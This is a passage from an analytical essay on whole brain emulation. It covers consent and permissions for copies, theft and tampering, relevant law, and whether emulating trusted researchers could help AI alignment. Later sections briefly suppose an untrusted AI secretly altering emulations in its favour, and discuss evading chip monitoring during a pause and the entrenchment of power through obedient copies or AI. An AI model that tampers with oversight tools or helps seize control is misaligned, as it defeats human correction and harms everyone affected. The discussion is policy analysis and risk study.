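| Permission | Who can give it | Why it needs a separate decision |
|---|---|---|
| To scan | The original | A destructive scan uses up the brain even if nobody ever runs the result |
| To store | The original, and each copy for saved states of itself | The file may outlast the company that promised to protect it |
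| To start | Only the original, since the copy doesn't exist yet | The copy may wake up decades later, among strangers |
| To copy | The original for an unused scan, and a running copy for itself | Each copy is another person who needs computing power and protection |
| To speed up or slow down | The running copy | At 100 times human speed, a friend's one-minute reply takes 100 minutes to arrive |
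| To edit | The running copy, beforehand | Afterwards, it may approve only because of the edit |
| To put to a task | The running copy | A surgeon may be happy to teach but unwilling to advise an army |
| To pause | The running copy | It can't restart itself |
| To delete | The running copy, or the original for an unused scan | Without a backup, nobody can undo it |

The scan itself needs unusually strong consent. Sandberg told Live Science that destroying a brain to emulate it would be equivalent to assisted suicide "with an unknown probability of 'success'". The surgeon should also name someone to make decisions for a copy that wakes up too damaged to make its own.

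In general, the original can decide for the copy until someone starts the file, and the running copy should decide for itself after that. But operators could get around this rule by starting every copy from the untouched scan. Suppose 1,000 copies of the surgeon begin the same job and 900 of them ask to stop within 400 hours. The next copy will still wake up willing, because it remembers only her original agreement. For its consent to mean much, the operator would have to tell it that 900 of the earlier copies asked to stop.

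### Whether the original can bind her copies

Suppose the surgeon promises that each of her copies will work for a hospital for ten years. Every copy remembers making that promise. If the copy is the same person as the surgeon, under whatever theory of identity, the promise is its own. People routinely hold their later selves to agreements, such as mortgages, that they come to regret. Binding promises also make copying affordable, because a lender who pays for a copy's hardware wants to know that the copy will work. The copy also wouldn't exist without the agreement.

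The main argument against letting the surgeon's consent bind her copy is that she gives up nothing by promising night work in a data centre, while the copy has to do it. She may also have a poor idea of what the work would be like, as Acevedo did. Patients can refuse an operation on the morning it is due, even though they remember signing the consent form.

If the copy is a new person, it never made the promise. Chomanski argues that an emulation can't accept or refuse being created into a condition where others control its survival. He contrasts this with air passengers, who depend on the pilot for their lives but chose to board. It doesn't matter much that the copy owes its existence to the agreement, since children owe their existence to their parents but don't owe them ten years of labour.

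I think the argument for binding fails even if the copy is the surgeon, because people can't irrevocably bind themselves to work. Courts may make an employee who breaks a contract pay damages, but they generally won't order the employee to do the work, and nobody can sell themselves into slavery. At most, the surgeon's promise could leave her copies owing damages.

Letting copies quit may not cost much. Suppose a hospital spends $100,000 to set up each of 1,000 copies, and each copy that stays works 10,000 hours. If 100 quit immediately, the $100 million setup cost is spread over the other 900, which adds about $1.11 to the cost of each hour. If half quit, it adds $10 an hour, but with that many quitting, the hospital should doubt that the surgeon understood what she was agreeing to.

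In Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)*, Karnofsky suggests that an emulated person could estimate whether her copies would cooperate by examining her own state of mind, since theirs would be the same. This works at the moment of copying but is less reliable once a copy learns that it is the copy.

### The temporary copy

That moment is important because Hanson expects a large demand for copies that exist for a day or less. In *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)*, Karnofsky describes something close to the best case. An emulated person with a deadline orders a temporary copy of herself, paying little attention to the explanation. She goes to sleep, wakes up in a pleasant hotel room and gets a video call from herself. She is the copy, and the caller would like her to write half of a report.

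The copy objects, "I didn't want to BE the copy!" The caller replies that after the day's work the copy will have dinner with her favourite people and go to sleep. Tomorrow someone with her body, friends and memories will wake up, missing only the memories of this day. The caller asks how that differs from an ordinary night. When the copy still refuses, the caller offers two alternatives. She can do the work and then retire to a community that runs very slowly, or she can stay at normal speed as something like an identical twin, but then neither of them may ever make a temporary copy again.

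Almost everything here favours consent. The work lasts a day, both versions want the same project to succeed, and the caller doesn't lie about who the copy is. But the first offer gives the copy no choice about ending. If she refuses to work, she loses the dinner and still ends that night. The caller also reads from notes in which the company instructs callers to describe ending as waking up "as the original", and the copy is worried about whether that is true. The only option that lets her refuse completely is staying at normal speed, which the caller mentions last.

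A fairer company would explain all the options before making the copy and repeat them when the copy woke up. It would also ask again at bedtime, since someone who was content that morning to lose the day may feel differently if it turned out to be interesting. Karnofsky thinks the company should ideally require a consultation first. The consultation should make clear how likely the customer is to find herself in the hotel room. If she orders 300 copies, 301 people will remember placing the order, and 300 of them will be temporary.

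Slow retirement also gives a copy very little life in each calendar year. At one cent an hour, a copy running at a thousandth of human speed costs about $88 a year, but after 50 calendar years it has lived for only 18 days. To live for 40 years by its own clock, it needs someone to keep the server running for 40,000 years. A fund of $4,400 earning 2% a year above inflation could cover this cost indefinitely, so money is a smaller problem than finding an institution that lasts that long.

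Sandberg points out in the Live Science interview that emulated people could have "partial deaths", in which they lose only what has happened since their last backup. This reasonably describes a copy that ends after one day while the original carries on, but it fits a copy that has worked for a year much less well. Sandberg leaves open whether someone could volunteer a copy for a painful or lethal experiment on these terms. The copy would feel the pain, so its own agreement, before and during the experiment, matters more than the volunteer's.

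### People who cannot agree

Someone who paid to have her brain preserved probably hoped to live again, which is a reason to start her emulation if the technology ever works, but not a reason to make her do a job. People who left their brains to research before emulation was possible may not have wanted to wake up at all, so the safer default is to store any scan of them without starting it. A relative may know what the dead person would have wanted, but a relative who stands to inherit the copies' earnings should not decide.

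According to Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, Karnofsky would at first allow only people aged 18 or over to be copied. The hardest case for this rule is a dying child whose parents see emulation as the only treatment left. Preserving the brain would let them put off the decision, but the child would be no more able to take part in it. Running the emulation would be cruel if it couldn't learn, because the child could never grow up.

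Prisoners can understand a scan as well as anyone, but they may not be free to refuse it. A prison could offer early release in return for a copy that works for the state. The copy would remember accepting the offer, but it would have to do the work and would not be freed. US rules on research with prisoners already forbid parole boards from taking participation into account. Such a ban would not help the copy, so a rule for emulation would also have to protect it.

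When someone steals a scan, nobody has given any of the nine permissions. If the police recover a file that the thieves never ran, they can delete it or return it to the owner. If a copy is already running, deleting it would end a victim's life, so the police should ask the copy what it wants, even if the original would prefer to have it deleted.

### Theft, ransom and tampering

Carboncopies warns that malware and ransomware could attack emulations' simulated neurons, and that someone could secretly "reprogram" an emulation. It suggests antivirus software, legal protection and backups. Backups help if an attacker destroys a file, but they also make theft more likely. If each storage site has a 1% chance of a break-in each year, the chance of at least one theft in 30 years is 26% with one site and 78% with five, assuming break-ins are independent. If a hospital refused to pay a ransom for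 a stolen copy of a surgeon, it would still have its own copy, but the thieves could hurt the one they had stolen.

A large file takes longer to steal, which gives the owner time to notice. Two petabytes, within the range that Schons expects a human emulation to need, would take about 18 days to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. In "Lena", engineers eventually compress Acevedo's image losslessly to about seven terabytes, which a thief could copy over the same connection in less than two hours.

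The thief also needs a computer that can run it. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation is comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing time, but could destabilise international politics if attackers can easily steal it. They tentatively favour developing emulation early, while slow processors would make its effects gradual, and developing it openly if the computers can be made secure. Developing it early would leave less time to write rules that protect the people copied. Openness also has to be limited to the software that runs the emulations and exclude the brain scans themselves.

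Tampering is harder to detect than theft. A company can check a stored scan by computing a short digital fingerprint and comparing it with an earlier one, since changing even one synapse would change the fingerprint. This doesn't work for a running emulation whose synapses are supposed to change with experience. To show that no one had edited the surgeon to make her more obedient, the company would have to keep a secure record of everything she experienced, rerun the emulation from an earlier state, and check that it ended up the same. But rerunning a year of her life would mean making another copy live through it, which would need separate permission.

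### What existing rules would reach

US federal rules on human research would cover a living volunteer in a federally funded scanning project. Researchers would have to explain the risks and let the volunteer withdraw at any time without penalty. But the rules define a human subject as a living individual, and a court might well decide that an emulation is not one. Even if the volunteer withdraws, researchers can often keep the data they have already collected, which in this case could be a person.

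Laws on donated tissue deal with what happens after death. In most US states, an adult can donate her body or parts of it for research and change her mind while she is alive. If she dies without deciding, her relatives can usually donate for her. They could let researchers study and perhaps scan her brain, but these laws were not written to decide whether anyone may run an emulation made from the scan.

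Donors may not control what researchers make from their tissue either. John Moore's doctors developed a valuable cell line from his spleen. In 1990 California's Supreme Court ruled that he didn't own the cells after their removal, but that he could sue because his doctors hadn't told him about their research and financial interests. The fictional courts in "Lena" rule against Acevedo on a similar question of control, but his copy, unlike Moore's cells, can have views about how it is used.

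Laws on digital replicas come closer to regulating how someone's copy may be used. Under a California law known as AB 2602, part of a contract for someone's services is unenforceable if it meets three conditions, which Fenwick's *California’s New AI Laws Limit Uses of Digital Likeness* lists:

- It allows a replica of the person's voice or likeness to do work that she would otherwise have done in person.
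- It gives no reasonably specific description of how the replica will be used.
- Neither a lawyer nor a union represented her in the negotiations.

All three have to apply, so a surgeon who had a lawyer could still be held to a vague clause. The law also covers only her voice and likeness. It might cover an emulation that lectures with her face, but probably not one that reads scans and types its opinions. New York has a similar law for contracts that people sign or change from January 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

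In June 2026 the US Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the NO FAKES Act, which would create a federal right in a person's voice and likeness (McDermott, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*). This right would protect the person who was copied, but it could be used against the copies. If a court treated an emulated surgeon as a replica, the original surgeon might be able to stop the emulation from speaking in its own voice. Perkins Coie describes a companion California law that restricts replicas of dead celebrities, under which heirs might be able to do the same.

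UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which its 194 member states adopted in November 2025, goes furthest on consent. It isn't legally binding, but Inside Privacy notes that governments may use it as a starting point for laws that are. The recommendation says people should be free to choose at any time whether to use neurotechnology or be subject to it. UNESCO's brochure about it defines neural data to include information about the structure of the nervous system, which fits a brain scan. UNESCO says governments should require either explicit consent or another legal basis before anyone collects, changes or shares such data. Because another legal basis would be enough, a government could pass a law that allowed scans without consent.

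The workplace rules are stricter. Workers must opt in individually and be able to opt out at any time, and employers may not use neural data for purposes the workers haven't agreed to. These rules would help a surgeon whose hospital wanted to scan her for one purpose and use the scan for another. They would protect her emulation less, because the recommendation concerns technology that interacts with the human nervous system, and an emulation has only a model of one. Under a literal reading, the emulated surgeon would count as the original's data, even though the emulated surgeon is also a worker who might want to opt out.

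### Rights for emulated people

Cold Takes proposes to close that gap by giving emulated people full legal rights, so that they are nobody's property. Before starting an emulated person, a company would have to explain her situation, give her some money and provide surroundings free of violence. It couldn't significantly change those surroundings without her consent, and it would have to stop running her if she asked. Copies could make further copies under the same conditions, and they would owe their creators nothing.

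Each copy would also start with a prepaid contract for computing power until at least 100 years after the original's birth. For a surgeon scanned at 45, that means 55 years, at a cost of about $4.8 million at $10 an hour. If her copy worked 12 hours a day for 20 of those years, the contract would cost $55 per hour worked, compared with $20 for a copy that pays only its running costs as it goes. That is still far below the $200 that a human professional might charge, so expertise could become much cheaper even with a guaranteed life. The guarantee would, however, rule out making copies for a single day, because each would need the same $4.8 million.

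The guarantee would have to specify a speed. Otherwise a company could run the surgeon at a thousandth of human speed for the full 55 years, at a cost of about $4,800, and she would experience only 20 days of life. The guarantee also lets the company stop running her when the contract expires, so an emulated person who couldn't afford to renew it would die.

Sandberg, whom Chomanski quotes, proposes that emulated people should own the hardware they run on, or have legal protection over it, since it is in a sense their body. He adds that encryption and tamper-resistant machines might help. Chomanski objects that the officials who enforced such protections would be as self-interested as everyone else. He has the same worry about licensing the people who make emulations, because companies with money at stake would try to influence who got a licence.

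He would rather give emulated people ways to leave. They could choose which country's laws protected them, and countries would compete for their taxes. If a person survives uploading, she could also hire a protection agency before the scan. But leaving requires someone to move the file, and a company that wanted to keep a surgeon could cut off her contact with the outside world. The right to leave would do little to protect her unless inspectors could speak to her privately and check that the company wasn't running other copies of her that it had never allowed to call anyone.

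## Emulating trusted people to make AI safer: the proposal and the case against it

Some supporters of emulation want emulated experts mainly to help make advanced AI safe. Developers don't yet know how to ensure that an AI system more capable than they are will pursue the goals they intended, a problem known as alignment. A faithful copy of a decent person would already have human goals. In May 2023 Sandberg co-chaired a meeting of about 30 researchers in Oxfordshire to discuss whether emulation could help. Foresight Institute's account of the meeting, *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), gives three conditions for the strategy to work: advanced AI must not arrive very soon, a concerted effort must be able to achieve emulation much sooner, and that effort must not create new dangers.

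### Three uses for a trusted copy

People who worry about AI usually want to slow it down or make alignment research more productive. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion of a talk by the researcher David Dalrymple, describes a third option, running the existing researchers faster. Dalrymple said his was the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. At the Oxfordshire meeting he proposed imaging expanded brain tissue on many machines in parallel, using experiments on organoids and slices of human brain to learn how neurons behave, and letting AI fill in what the images don't show.

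The 2026 memo that priced an hour of an emulated person's time at $40,000 also estimates that 1% of the AI chips likely to exist at the end of 2027 could run about 50 emulated people, at up to five times human speed. Together they would do at most 250 years' worth of thinking in a year. Hiring 250 more people would provide as much for far less money, so the plan makes sense only if a few researchers are so much better than the rest that no amount of hiring can replace them.

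A more ambitious plan is to improve an emulated person step by step until she is more capable than any AI. In *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, Rao (2024) reports that a group at the institute's next meeting, in Berkeley, believed that emulation could produce superhuman minds that were "aligned by default". Maria Avramidou of Oxford argued there that nobody would have to specify values for such a mind, because it would start with human ones.

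It would be difficult to preserve the emulated person's values while making her much more intelligent. Ordinary drugs can change someone's personality, and this would be a far bigger change. Her builders could save a copy before each step and ask it whether the new version still seemed like her. That would catch crude mistakes, but a version that could outwit any AI could presumably also fool her earlier self.

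The most modest idea is to study an emulation as a working example of human values. Researchers could pause it during a moral decision, change one circuit and run the decision again, which they can't do with a living person. Mineault argued at the Berkeley meeting that virtual brains in general have a similar advantage, because researchers can observe every part of them and repeat any experiment exactly.

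The memo is sceptical of this proposal. Language models have already learned much about human values from human writing, and researchers can interview living people without destroying their brains. One person is also a poor sample of humanity. So an emulation would be an expensive way to find out what people value. It might still reveal how a brain turns values into decisions, but neuroscientists would probably learn much of that long before anyone finished an emulation.

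Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the best-known discussion of whether emulation should come before other advanced AI. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours draws on it to list the advantages of emulation coming first. Emulations would probably inherit human motives. People have long experience of understanding human minds, so they might notice trouble sooner than they would with an unfamiliar AI. Researchers are also very likely to emulate a worm before a human, which would give society some warning.

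Bostrom did not recommend emulation outright, however, because ordinary AI would probably follow it, and humanity would then go through two dangerous transitions instead of one. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of a chapter of the book, emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, but it is unclear whether it reduces the total risk.

Suppose that going straight to advanced AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and that the arrival of emulations carries a 5% risk. If emulated researchers then cut the risk from AI to 12%, the total risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.88, or about 16%, so developing emulations first is safer. If they cut it only to 17%, the total is about 21%, slightly worse than going straight to advanced AI.

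### Arriving too late

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI development a good deal. By this they mean AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers in the world if it couldn't have both. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that Anthropic, a leading AI company, is now making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI does part of the research.

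Human emulation is much further away. Participants in the Berkeley meeting estimated that it would take about ten years of research and another five to build the first emulation, at a cost of $2 billion to $4 billion. On that estimate it would arrive in about 2039, while Schons's optimistic date is the late 2040s. Even if the AI forecast is ten years too early, AI would probably still come first.

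Advanced AI might then speed up the work on emulation. The memo's author expects it to take over tracing neurons and designing experiments, but the physical steps would still take time. Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before anyone can study how they learn. Brain tissue needs weeks of chemical treatment, and a careful team would test the whole process on mice before destroying a human brain. The author estimates that the work would take about six months if nearly everything worked the first time, and more realistically over a year. By then AI would itself have been doing alignment research for a year.

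The plan would also be circular, since AI that nobody yet trusts would build the emulated people who are supposed to check it. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. If such an AI had goals of its own, it could alter an emulation in its favour, and humans would find the change very hard to detect.

Some workshop participants prefer a quicker route, which they call "lo-fi" emulation. They would record a great deal of a person's brain activity and behaviour, then train an AI model to reproduce both. Rao gives one estimate of seven years and $1 billion to $2 billion for a human, but the group that worked on the idea allowed up to 20 years.

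The main reason to trust an emulation is that it copies the mechanisms that produce human values, so it should have those values too. A model trained to match someone's behaviour would be a simulation by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, and this reason wouldn't apply to it. It might match the person in every recorded situation and still act quite differently in a new one, which is the problem alignment researchers already have with AI. The same problem arises to a lesser extent whenever builders of a true emulation use machine learning to fill gaps in the scan. The result could resemble the person for 30 seconds and slowly become more alien as it learns.

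### Trusting someone with that much power

A person who is trustworthy today might not remain so as an emulation. 80,000 Hours points out that humans can be selfish and cruel, and that their motives might change in such a strange environment. An emulated researcher running at five times human speed would experience five days for every one her friends lived. She might also have more influence over the future than any head of state, and nobody knows how people would behave in that position.

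The memo's author doubts that an emulation of a trusted person would be more trustworthy than a well-designed AI, even at the start. Developers can see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside a brain, and they will have tested the model far more thoroughly. This is compatible with the claim that people would understand an emulation better, because that claim is about understanding character. We can often tell that a colleague is lying or discouraged without knowing anything about her neurons, but researchers have much less feel for a language model's character, even though they can measure every number in it.

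One answer is to avoid depending on a single person. *A world of competing human emulations* suggests emulating more than ten people once the technology has been well tested, and eventually perhaps everyone. If each of 20 people independently has a 5% chance of abusing the power, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, but the chance that most do is negligible. Emulating many people therefore helps only if the others can stop any one of them before she seizes control.

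Competition is a harder problem for this plan. A critic in the same discussion asks who would win if one company ran only faithful human copies while another redesigned its minds for pure intelligence, even if they stopped resembling people. Even faithful copies could change as a group. Avramidou applied the theory of natural selection to emulations, in which whatever makes a mind produce more copies tends to spread. In a group of 1,000 emulated people, there might be only one who likes copying herself. If her copies double in number every month and nobody else's do, they will outnumber everyone else within ten months, although no individual's values have changed. Avramidou thinks people could shape the environment so that emulations benefit from cooperating with humans. Requiring outside permission for new copies would be one way to start.

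### Partial knowledge of brains

In 2014 Bostrom predicted in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* that work on emulation would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI, which borrows the brain's methods without copying anyone's brain. He expected this to happen before researchers could produce even a crude and distorted copy of a human mind. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum turns the worry into an argument that emulation research is harmful by default:

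1. Researchers can't jump from no emulation to a complete one. On the way they will learn to model parts of a brain, such as one type of neuron or the rules by which synapses change.
2. AI companies will use whatever makes those parts intelligent. They are better equipped to do so than neuroscientists, and they don't need the rest of the brain.
3. A good learning rule is useful by itself, whereas humane behaviour may require many parts of the brain to work together. Researchers will therefore be able to extract intelligence well before they can copy a person.
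4. The research does harm until it succeeds completely, and most projects will stop short of that.

The post's author considers several ways to avoid this problem. A project could work in secret, but one large enough to emulate a human would probably leak. It could leave out the learning rules, but the copy would then stay accurate for only a minute or so and be little more useful than a language model. The author is somewhat less worried about research that only maps the brain's wiring, since a map need not reveal how brains learn.

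The memo gives a much smaller estimate of the harm. It puts neuroscience's contribution to AI progress at 3%, and an extra $100 million for emulation at 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying these gives 0.21% of a year, so the money would bring advanced AI forward by about 0.8 days, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 4 days. The 3% figure is based partly on a list of 20 important ideas in AI, only two of which came directly from the study of brains, the later in 1989.

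This calculation is reassuring about a modest grant to a field far from its goal, but it doesn't refute the argument about spillover. The post's author accepts that AI has taken little from neuroscience so far, but thinks this is because neuroscientists haven't yet learned much worth taking, and that a project close to emulating a human would have learned a great deal. If a large programme had a 10% chance of finding a learning rule that brought advanced AI forward by two years, the expected acceleration would be 73 days, which no average based on past spending would predict.

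If Lifland and colleagues are right, though, spillover hardly matters, because research that takes a decade to reveal the brain's methods can't speed up AI that arrives next year. Forecasts that AI will arrive very soon weaken both the case for emulation research and the case against it.

### Loyal copies and permanent rule

The first group to develop emulation could use its copies to extend its lead. *Superintelligence 27* notes that this might let the group go on to develop AI with little interference from rivals. It could work carefully without racing, but everyone else would have to hope that it had good intentions.

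Loyal copies would also remove a traditional check on rulers, who need many people to carry out their orders. If each of 1,000 officials has an independent 1% chance of exposing an illegal plan, someone almost certainly will. A thousand fresh copies of one loyal official will probably all keep quiet. Anyone who stole the official's scan could gain the same advantage. Obedient AI poses this danger too, and will probably do so sooner and more cheaply. An emulated person has a conscience and can refuse, so a ruler who wanted complete obedience might prefer the AI.

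Karnofsky worries more about how long such a ruler could last. Dictators have always died eventually, and circumstances have changed around them. On Cold Takes, he points out that emulated people need not age and that their surroundings need not change. A ruler who controlled the software could program the virtual world to block any action that threatened the regime, or to return everyone to an earlier state. Outsiders could still attack the computers, but these might be light-years away by then. He adds that the same tools could prevent anyone from becoming a dictator or removing basic rights.

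In *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?*, Hanson replied that this overlooks competition. Emulated people would do most of the world's work, including building and maintaining the computers they run on. If a ruler replaced them with copies from generations ago, the copies would know how to work only in a world that no longer existed. Spying and censorship cost money too. Suppose a free society and a totalitarian one start with economies of the same size, but the free economy doubles every year while the totalitarian one takes 1.1 years because of these costs. After 50 years, the free economy would be about 23 times as large.

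Hanson worries about a world government, which would have no competitors, and he thinks emulation makes one more likely because most emulated people would live in one or a few huge cities. Karnofsky answered that a ruler could reset people's minds but keep useful information such as research results, so less would be lost in a reset. He agreed that the danger is greatest under a world government, or where distant settlements are easy to defend. They disagree more about how often these conditions would arise than about what is possible.

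Neither has much evidence on that point. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky calls his own account of permanent rule "pretty hand-wavy". Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* examines in more detail whether institutions could last that long, but it mostly makes claims about what is feasible, not what is likely.

### During a pause in AI development

A long pause would remove much of the timing problem. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. The estimate from the Berkeley meeting would just fit into that period, but Schons's would not. The memo's author guesses there is only about a 1% chance that emulations are useful and governments also agree on a pause.

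The benefit of funding emulation now depends on when the pause starts. The memo considers a pause that begins after AI has become capable enough to help finish an emulation in 12 months. It estimates that spending $100 million beforehand would shorten that time by about 0.3 months. If the pause is equally likely to collapse in any month and lasts 12 months on average, the chance that it survives for t months is e^(−t/12). The spending would then raise the chance that emulation is ready in time from e^(−12/12), or 36.8%, to e^(−11.7/12), or 37.7%.

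If governments paused AI before it could do this work, people would have to develop emulation largely by themselves, and funding would matter much more. If the work took 20 years, or 15 with a large programme, and the pause lasted 13 years on average, the programme would raise the chance of finishing before it ended from 21% (e^(−20/13)) to 32% (e^(−15/13)).

A pause would also give living researchers more than a decade to work on alignment at ordinary salaries, so there would be little reason to run copies of them at high speed. Gradually improving an emulated person would become more realistic, because nobody would be building ordinary AI that overtook her in the meantime.

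Spillover from brain research to AI would become more dangerous during a pause, however, because governments would probably enforce the pause by monitoring large collections of chips. If brain research revealed a much more efficient way to learn, someone might build advanced AI with too few chips for inspectors to notice. Governments would therefore want to keep the brain's learning rules secret, but secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to check that whoever controlled the first emulations was not using them to take power.
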